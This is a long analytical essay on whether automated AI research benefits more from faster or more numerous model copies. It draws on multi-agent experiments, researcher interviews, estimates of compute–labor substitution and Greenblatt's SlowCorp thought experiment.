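A value of γ compares two speeds, but a company can run its copies at any speed in between. Along the frontier, it gains from a little more speed as long as the local γ is below 1/λ − 1, which is about 0.4 if λ is 0.7, 1.5 if λ is 0.4, and 2.3 if λ is 0.3. Since γ starts near zero at the slow end and climbs steeply at the fast end, a company should speed its copies up a little even if its λ is high, and stop short of the maximum speed even if its λ is low.

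In the InferenceX case, suppose that the first 2.5-fold increase in speed only doubles the cost per token, as in the fast modes, and that going from 2.5 to 10.4 times the original speed accounts for the rest of the cost increase. If λ is 0.4, a company that stops at 2.5 times the original speed has 1.3 times the labor it started with, while one that continues to 10.4 has only 1.05 times. Comparing only the two endpoints makes speed look nearly worthless, although a moderate increase would be a good purchase.

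The condition also assumes that a copy with faster tokens does all its work faster. If each slow copy spends half its time waiting for tests and experiments, generating tokens 10.4 times as fast makes it only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Because the chips can serve other copies during the waits, the company has to cut the number of copies by a factor of about 54 instead of 307. At a λ of 0.4, it still ends up with only 0.37 times the labor, compared with 1.05 times under the simple formula.

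A real company could run its copies at different speeds, giving the fast ones the longest chains of dependent steps and the slow ones the separate leads. If it has enough chips for 100,000 slow copies and moves a tenth of those chips to an eightfold speedup at Ultrafast's price, it gets about 200 fast copies and keeps 90,000 slow ones. Losing 10,000 slow copies reduces the slow fleet's output by about 4% if λ is 0.4, and by about 7% if λ is 0.7. The formula can't add the work of the two groups together, but 200 fast copies working on whatever is holding up the others could easily make up for a loss that small.

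*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that additional research may become harder to parallelize as the number of researchers grows, which would lower λ. Greenblatt assumes a similar pattern in his post, with a λ of about 0.7 when a company goes from 800 to 4,000 researchers and about 0.3 when it goes from 4,000 to 200,000. Under these assumptions, the value of speed depends on how many copies a company runs. If a company with 4,000 copies switched to a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at twice the cost per token, the same budget would run only 800 copies, and its research labor would fall by about a fifth. If a company with 200,000 copies made the same switch, it would have 40,000 left, and its labor would rise by about half.

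## How well research has been divided among people and AI agents

Growth data can't show whether λ, the exponent that sets how much research extra workers add, is closer to 0.3 or 0.7 for AI researchers. Tests in which several workers share one task give more direct evidence, although most measure something slightly different from λ.

### Teams of people

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and the people who teach them have to stop their own work. Larger groups also need more communication. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950.

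Brooks's law is a manager's generalization from experience about people who join a project late. It gives no figure for how much a project would gain from starting with a larger team.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied team size in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it drew on, and as developing existing ideas if later authors cited both. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work and large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Forecasters can't get λ from this result, because it compares finished works and doesn't measure how many of them a given number of researchers would produce, or how quickly.

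### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

AI agents are much easier to test than people, because an experimenter can give the same task to one copy or a hundred. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers open-ended questions by searching the web. A lead agent splits each question among subagents, which search separately and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent.

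The group also used many more tokens. A blog post about the system, *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, gives Anthropic's typical figures of about 4 times as many tokens as a chat for a single agent and about 15 times as many for a group, which means a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a single agent with four times the token budget might have closed much of the gap.

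Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this problem by giving groups and single agents the same total number of reasoning tokens. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In the simplest groups, the agents had no contact and a final step combined their answers. Other groups had a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both.

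| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a group, from worst structure to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, dividing the work made almost no difference (−0.3%), but the results varied widely, and Kim and colleagues read the agents' logs to see why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others studied company filings or operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A group assigned one agent to each step, although only the agent doing the crafting had anything useful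 to do, and the agents then used up their limited tokens on messages to each other.

These budgets were only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each agent in a group had very few left to think with. Most groups were small, and the largest had nine agents. A research project would give each agent a much larger budget. The contrast between the financial and planning tasks probably carries over to larger budgets, since it depends on the structure of the work, but the size of the losses may not.

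Kim and colleagues measured success but not time saved. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on time in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others that share files and a message board. A single agent that wrote as many tokens as the whole group achieved about four fifths of the group's gain in quality but took about three times as long as the group. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times rather than measuring them. Groups didn't help on the coding benchmarks.

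The training seems to matter a lot. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same company structure, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Extra copies of today's models may therefore give a low return partly because companies haven't yet trained them for this kind of work, and λ could rise as they do.

### Building software together

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a much longer job. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. With no coordinator, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and moved on to the next task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux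 operating system, for just under $20,000.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them. Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. This approach stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant program. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

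Carlini got the agents working in parallel again with a new test that used GCC, a compiler known to work. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then ran, the fault lay outside that small set of files, and if it failed, the agent could narrow the search further. Each agent had a different set, so the agents found different bugs. Carlini had shortened the longest chain of steps without adding agents. A company would have to do this repeatedly, or have its agents do it, to keep a large number of copies busy.

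The agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Some of this reading was needed to share context, because every session began in a fresh environment and the agent had to work out the state of the project from notes and progress files. If all 16 agents ran for the full two weeks, each wrote only about seven tokens per second on average, well below the speed of a model of this kind. Much of their time must have gone on reading, running tests or sitting idle, and faster token generation would have shortened only some of that.

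Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, called the result "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes on his blog. Carlini had no smaller team to compare with, so his experiment doesn't measure how much the extra agents added.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of agents. They gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access, and scored the rebuilt programs by the share of tests they passed. As in Carlini's project, the agents claimed their own tasks and merged their own work. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

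For one of the programs, a document converter called pandoc, the number of agents went up to 1,024. A single agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added about four percentage points. Larger groups also reached a given score sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, while 32 agents needed an hour and 8 needed an hour and a half.

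Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used a much larger group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, to produce the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a group of that size can finish a very hard piece of work, but it isn't evidence about λ because there was no smaller group to compare it with.

Agents that don't know about each other do much worse. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents with separate requirements changed the same code at the same time. When the requirements complemented each other, the final code met both 53% of the time, compared with 72% when a single agent had both. When they contradicted each other, it met both 19% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. Letting the agents run the tests that would judge the final code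 helped little, so the problem was coordination rather than a lack of feedback.

Communication between agents also uses resources. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens they used. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. Wu and colleagues compare this to Brooks's law. But agents may have used fewer tokens each only because each did less work, so the results don't show that eight agents finish sooner or produce better software than four or sixteen.

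If every agent reads every other agent's notes, each has more to read as the group grows. Suppose each agent posts a 1,000-token note every hour. In a group of ten, each agent has 9,000 tokens an hour to read, which is trivial. In a group of 10,000, each would have about 10 million, far more than it could hold in context. A large group therefore has to summarize, divide into teams or leave most notes unread, and then some agents will repeat work others have already done.

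### One machine-learning problem

Research is harder to divide than software with a known specification, because nobody knows beforehand which ideas will work. Several groups have tested agents on nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the usual setup, called autoresearch, an agent edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, scored in bits per byte (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the score improves, then tries another.

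*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a single agent with a group of nine. Three of the nine proposed experiments and six ran them, and all nine could read a shared record of results and dead ends. The group improved the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65. When both started from a program that the group had already improved, the group found seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was only a recalibration of the starting score, but the group's first improvement was a change that the single agent never proposed.

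Gao and colleagues counted experiments rather than hours, and the nine agents used more tokens. Their test shows that extra thinking can make each experiment more valuable, which is useful for a company short of experiment compute. It doesn't show how much faster nine agents would finish.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), using four agents brought no gain on nanochat, although it helped on three other tasks and raised the score by 21% on one of them, a programming-contest problem. The difference from Gao and colleagues' result may come from how the agents worked together. The four agents ran in parallel without communicating, while Gao and colleagues' nine agents shared a record and reorganized themselves as results came in. When Gao and colleagues removed the shared record and the discussion, the nanochat score clearly worsened, from 0.978 to 0.983. The score was equally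 bad when they kept both but fixed the teams in advance, so a shared record isn't enough by itself.

In the forgetting study, too, the agents leveled off even when they could communicate. They did better when they periodically restarted without their session history, which fits the earlier finding that a model explores less once it has seen its own previous answers.

Other tests on nanochat varied the number of chips. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs on many computers, gave one Claude agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, compared with 10 on one GPU, and reached its best score about nine times as fast as a simulated one-GPU run. An agent with one GPU tries one change at a time, but this one tested six model widths at once and saw immediately that wider was better. The first 200 or so experiments improved the score by 0.022, and the last 200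 by less than 0.0001.

One agent kept 16 GPUs supplied with five-minute experiments, so a second agent would have helped only by bringing better ideas. Running jobs in parallel also takes some skill. In *ResearchGym* (2026), parallel runs generally gave worse results than sequential ones, and one agent that started three training runs at once got empty logs back and scored zero.

*Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* is a secondhand account of a test in which Karpathy gave eight agents, four Claude and four Codex, a GPU each and had them try to remove one component of nanochat without making the model worse. Running them in parallel worked, but their scientific judgment was poor under each structure he tried, so adding more copies would mostly produce more weak experiments.

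### Why copies have the same ideas

People working on the same problem bring different educations and habits to it, but copies of one model have the same weights, and they tend to propose the same things if they also have the same instructions and read the same files. Random token sampling makes their proposals differ, but often only in details. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents worked for days to improve a language model and converged on a single collection of training data. The paper describes this as a shared version of the "idea basin", a small set of ideas that a single agent keeps returning to.

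In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly extra copies stop helping. They ran up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 12 tasks lasting 12 hours each, from speeding up GPU programs to formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the copies worked independently, 50 copies achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain from 100.

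Simple statistics explain most of this. If the score of one attempt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in copies therefore adds less than the one before. The gain also depends on σ, so copies that all do roughly the same thing add very little however many there are.

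Sharing findings raises a group's mean score. Wang and colleagues had ten copies share notes on a forum. On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into categories, a single copy scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. By the formula, the best of 100 separate copies should score about 82 and the best of ten teams about 92, an advantage of 13%. The measured advantage was 17%. With 100 agents in total, teams of ten beat separate agents by an average of 27% across all 12 tasks.

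Wang and colleagues tried very large teams of agents on four tasks. On each task, the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than one team of 100. Members of small teams benefited from copying each other, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, the same habit leads everyone to one solution and ends the search early. The evidence is thin, with one to five runs for each large team size. Some of the decline may also come from the forum, whose index listed only new and unread posts for the largest teams.

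On three tasks, teams did worse than independent copies when a manager agent assigned all the work and the other agents couldn't talk to each other, because they had to wait for the manager. On the financial tasks of Kim and colleagues, however, groups with a coordinator did best. The difference may be that a coordinator can divide a financial report into known parts in advance, but not an open-ended search.

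### What copies can do that people can't

The newcomers Brooks described slowed a project because somebody had to teach them. A new copy of a model already has the same general knowledge as every other copy, so nobody has to stop work to train it. It still has to learn the particular project, as Carlini's agents did at the start of each session, but it can do so in minutes by reading.

Copies can also share far more of their work than people do. In Zarov and colleagues' company structure, every agent can read the full record of what any other agent has done. The shared record in Gao and colleagues' system included failures, which human researchers rarely write up. When Gao and colleagues removed the record and all discussion, performance on one biology task fell by more than half. Useful habits also spread quickly. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, after one agent began announcing its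 experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same.

Identical knowledge and shared logs reduce the overhead that Brooks worried about, but they also make the copies more alike. A company can counter this by keeping teams apart, giving them different instructions, or mixing models, but mixing does not always help. Kim and colleagues found that groups of different models under a coordinator did about 13 points worse than groups of only the stronger model.

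### From these results to λ

A test gives a fair estimate of λ if it measures how much sooner a larger group reaches the same result. If n times as many agents take 1/S of the time, then

λ = ln S / ln n

Only two of the experiments come close to this.

| Test | Agents | Time to a similar result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 30% of tests on pandoc | 8 → 32 | 90 → 60 minutes | 0.29 |
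| Zhan and colleagues, 30% of tests on pandoc | 32 → 128 | 60 → 30 minutes | 0.50 |
| Zarov and colleagues, average of 12 benchmarks | 1 → 9 | One third of the time | 0.50 |

From 8 to 128 agents, the pandoc figures imply a λ of 0.40. This matches the most pessimistic value in the debate over forecasts, but the match means little because the times come from checkpoints that seem to be half an hour apart. The true speedup could be as low as 2 (λ = 0.25), or it could be 6 (λ = 0.65) if the 128 agents needed only 15 minutes. Zarov and colleagues' figure depends on calculated times and on a model they trained for the purpose.

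For the other experiments, a comparison with λ isn't legitimate:

- In Anthropic's research system, quality and total tokens rose together, and there is no measure of how long a single agent would have needed for the same quality.
- The nine agents of Gao and colleagues used more tokens on the same number of experiments, and the comparison leaves out elapsed time.
- SkyPilot's ninefold speedup on 16 GPUs would give an exponent of 0.79, but for chips, since there was only one agent.
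- Kim and colleagues held tokens fixed and measured success, so their results show what division costs and not how much time it saves.
- The final scores of Zhan and colleagues rose by a factor of 1.5 from 1 to 128 agents, which looks like an exponent of only 0.08. But the tests still failing after six hours are presumably the hard ones, so a 1.5 times higher score probably takes much more than 1.5 times the work.

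If λ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the fast modes that AI companies sell would be worth buying for automated research, since they pay off when λ is below about 0.57. But a company's λ could easily be outside this range. All the agents in these tests worked on one task at a time, whereas a company can spread its copies over many separate projects and lose less to duplication. Every task also had an automatic score, which much of AI research lacks. On the other hand, a company might run hundreds of thousands of copies, and going from 128 to 1,024 agents on pandoc brought little improvement.

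Wang and colleagues let single agents work on the network task for 6 or 12 hours. The longer session raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. An agent that ran twice as fast would do in 6 hours roughly what an ordinary one does in 12, apart from the time it spends waiting for programs to run. Doubling the number of agents therefore raised the score far more than doubling the speed would have.

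The break-even condition assumes that a copy running twice as fast gets twice as much done, but that didn't hold on this task. Agents in the forgetting study also leveled off, gaining only 1.2% over the second half of their budget on the contest problem. If automated researchers get stuck like this, a faster copy will only get stuck sooner, whatever the value of λ. But the 12-hour test used a single task and a small model, and the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that newer models keep making progress for longer.

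## When experiments, not thinking, set the pace

AI researchers test an idea mainly by training a model with it and measuring the result. A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. If a project is mostly waiting, a company gains little from more copies or faster ones.

A training run takes some minimum time even when chips are plentiful, because each step builds on the previous one and the chips have to exchange results between steps. When chips are scarce, experiments also have to wait for them. Buying more chips shortens the wait, but beyond some point it no longer shortens the run itself.

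Experiments have been using most of the chips in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models. AI models that do research are starting to compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't say how large the share had become.

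### A cycle of thinking and waiting

Suppose a researcher works in 20-hour cycles, with ten hours spent planning a run, writing the code and studying the results, and ten hours taken by the run itself. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast does its part in 12 minutes but still waits ten hours for the run. Its cycle takes 10.2 hours, so it works only about twice as fast overall. This is Amdahl's law again, with the training run as the part that can't speed up. Even an infinitely fast copy could only double the researcher's speed.

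Fifty copies at ordinary speed would do no better on this one line of research, because even if they divided the planning perfectly, they would also finish it in 12 minutes. They could instead run 50 cycles side by side, but each cycle would get a fiftieth of the chips unless the company had 50 times as many for experiments.

But a copy that waits ten hours after every 12 minutes of thought has good reason to change how it works. It could shorten its runs by training smaller models or by stopping a run as soon as it looks like a failure. If the average run took one hour, the cycle would take 1.2 hours and the copy would get through almost 17 times as many cycles as a person, although each run would probably teach it less. It could also think harder before each run. If it spent two hours thinking in every cycle, it would do the equivalent of 100 hours of human thought. If that made each run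 three times as informative, the copy would make progress five times as fast as a person, even with ten-hour runs.

How much planning is best depends on how quickly its returns diminish. Suppose the value of a run grows with the square root of the thought that goes into it. A person then does best by thinking for ten hours per ten-hour run, as the researcher in this example does. The fast copy should also think for ten hours, which is equivalent to 500 hours of human thought. Its cycle is back to 20 hours, but each of its runs is worth about seven times as much as one of the researcher's.

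Fiftyfold speed could bring a twofold or sevenfold gain, depending on whether extra thought keeps improving the experiments. Nobody has shown that the square-root rule holds over a fiftyfold range. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt's post about imaginary AI companies, suspected that thinking longer about experiment design brings steeply diminishing returns.

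Extra copies can also add thought to each run, but some of it is wasted. If 50 copies plan each run together for ten hours and λ is 0.4, their 500 hours count as only about 48. By the square-root rule, each run is then worth 2.2 times as much as a run planned by one person, or 3.9 times as much if λ is 0.7.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought asked five researchers to consider a similar case, with 30 fast copies of every colleague while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewers assumed the company had extra chips to run the copies, so the copies took no compute from experiments. If people spent half their time waiting and didn't change how they worked, a thirtyfold speedup would make them 1.9 times as fast overall.

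Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra thinking wouldn't help enormously. Even so, Forethought summarized their estimates of overall AI progress as 2 to 20 times the usual pace. The table converts the individual answers into speedups. The last four rows mostly concern the experimental part of a project, not the whole project.

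| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of their own past projects | 1.5× | 2–10× | 8–11× or more | 10× | No estimate |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5–3× | 3.3× | 20× | 2.5–10× | 3–10× |
| No bugs | 1.3× | 1.5–2× | 2–5× | 2–5× | 1.05× |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15× | Less than for bugs | 2–4× | 2–5× | 1.1–1.15× |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05× | More than for bugs | 10× | "Massively" faster | 1.15–1.2× |
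| Better division of staff and chips | 1.2× | About the same as for bugs | 10–100× | Little | 1.05× |

Estimates of overall progress vary partly because they cover different time spans. Researcher 4 thought the company would make three years of progress in under four months, a tenfold speedup, but would take three or four years to make ten years of progress. That fits a company that uses up the easy improvements and then runs short of chips. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow over longer periods. One of the five thought a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would probably appear within three to ten years, and much sooner with abundant thinking.

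The widest disagreement about experiments is over how far a company could shrink them. Most of the cost of a small run is the time spent writing the code, so a company with almost unlimited programmers could do many more of them at little expense. But small runs can mislead. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a company that experimented only on models that small could have dropped it.

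They also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One said that planning experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and better planning would find those more often. Fixing bugs would help small runs most, because researchers usually test their code on small runs before they start a large one.

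These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew through work and thought best represented researchers who expect fast progress. Each also gave a single figure for speed and headcount combined. One warned that the work might be hard to divide, and that engineers can slow a project by making work for each other, such as code to review. That problem comes from adding copies rather than making them faster.

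### Can thought replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits research output.

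The usual formula for combining the two is

research output = ( q K^ρ + (1 − q) L^ρ )^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labor, and q is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1 and K stays constant, output has a ceiling, however much labor is added. Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling for several values of ρ in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with equal weights on compute and labor. The middle column below gives the results of the same formula for a fiftyfold increase in labor.

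| σ | Pace of research with 50 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 3.5× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 4.9× | 32× |
| 1 | 7.1× | None |
| 2.58 | 19× | None |

Setting σ to 0.5 gives the same answer as the fast copy that never changes its routine, and setting σ to 1 gives the same answer as the copy that plans under the square-root rule, because the mathematics is the same in each case.

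The answer also depends on the weight given to compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill assume a σ of 1 but give compute about two thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to research labor to about a third. Fifty times the labor would then make research only 3.7 times as fast.

The value of 0.71 comes from a study of American factories, and Davidson thinks it is too low for AI research. Such estimates come from data where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by several factors of ten. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who think faster. AI researchers can also do small test runs, which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually adapt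 how they work to their new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganize their work in days or weeks.

He puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds it implausible that even unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't reach ten times today's pace. That judgment draws on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, so it is much the same kind of evidence as the interviews. The most cautious of the five interviewees would probably not find such a low ceiling implausible.

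### Two opposite estimates from one dataset

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly in AI companies. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research, which implies

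ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w their pay and r the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which assumes that a company learns little from small runs and needs experiments close in size to its largest models. In this version, research depends on K divided by the compute used to train those models, which is roughly the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking brings no progress without extra experiments.

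The results conflict because, relative to pay, the price of a given amount of compute fell steeply over the decade while the cost of a near-frontier training run rose, since the largest runs grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of a given amount of compute, they treated it as a substitute for staff, since they could have kept the same mix of the two and spent a smaller share on compute. If it is the cost of a near-frontier run, they behaved as if they couldn't do without compute, because they spent a growing share on it even as it became more expensive.

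The data behind the second estimate are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier runs constant. It also means that research compute has no independent variation once the regression accounts for training compute, which alone pushes σ toward zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Their ratio is also far from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments got nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources probably define training differently, but the difference shows how little outsiders know about the quantity that matters most here.

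The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward. With another way of calculating the price of compute it is 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. They stress that their evidence comes from only four companies and that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation.

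Neither estimate has settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves limits on experiments to future work.

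A narrower dispute is whether research needs near-frontier runs. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier runs that supply can support has fallen over the past ten years. If these runs were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Each efficiency improvement also lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic commenting on Greenblatt's post asked whether researchers could have invented tool use and reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

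Greenblatt had already suggested in the same discussion that a company could aim for smaller models, and the skeptic agreed that this was plausible. The company might make its largest run about 1,000 times smaller, which he equated to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and do far more experiments near the new scale. This seems like a good strategy if the experiments speed up research enough to make up those four years quickly, but less so if the most valuable discoveries appear only in very large models.

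### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the argument, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, approach the question without estimating σ. They imagine three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute but have very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
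| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading company that has expanded fast | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems have taken over its research. Each of AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AI researchers works 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt supposes that algorithms have already improved enough that training a model at roughly the level of GPT-4 takes 100 chips about a week.

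The argument starts with SlowCorp, which has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, a fiftieth of the time, and no one better than today's median. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done, even with all its chips. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves.

Greenblatt then compares this with the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Time again grows 50-fold and quality again improves, but staff grow 50-fold instead of fivefold. Unless something special happens at exactly the level of today's researchers, the second step should bring at least as large a gain as the first, which was about tenfold. His best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp therefore has to explain why SlowCorp would be so much slower, or accept that SlowCorp wouldn't be much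 slower.

### Where the steps may differ

The most obvious difference is that extra staff become less useful as a company grows. Greenblatt accounts for this by making the second increase in headcount ten times the first. With his λ of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each is worth about a threefold gain. The 0.3 is an assumption, but a harsh one, so the argument doesn't depend on a generous value.

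People also need time to get into a project, so they get more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. He adds that some work is similarly hard to fit into a year, so 50 years may also be worth more than 50 times as much as one, but he expects the problem to be worse for SlowCorp.

One reader objected that AI companies have built their methods around today's ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and doesn't know how to use them. If it had always had that ratio, it would have automated its searches for good settings and learned to finish its largest training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. AutomatedCorp is less handicapped because its staff have decades to adapt. This objection weakens the first step more than the other objections do,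 because the tenfold guess may reflect a sudden change in the ratio as well as a shortage of labor.

Training runs cause a related problem, because a normal large run takes longer than a week and SlowCorp couldn't finish one. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this and suppose that runs can be divided across chips as finely as necessary, or that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. He also asks them to ignore AutomatedCorp's apparent ability to leave a run going for years. Another reader couldn't ignore these differences. He compared SlowCorp with a company that has 200,000 chips for 50 years but whose staff work only 200 hours in that time, and thought the second company would achieve much more. If so, part of SlowCorp's weakness is a shortage of time for training runs rather than for thinking.

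AutomatedCorp has the same shortage. The real company it represents has one calendar year, so a run that takes at least a month uses up at least a twelfth of it. Researchers who think 50 times as fast would experience that month as more than four years of waiting.

### Slower aliens

A deeper objection is that a company's inputs can be in balance, so that losing much of one hurts far more than gaining more of it helps. Greenblatt compares this to a wheat field, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the water wouldn't help much.

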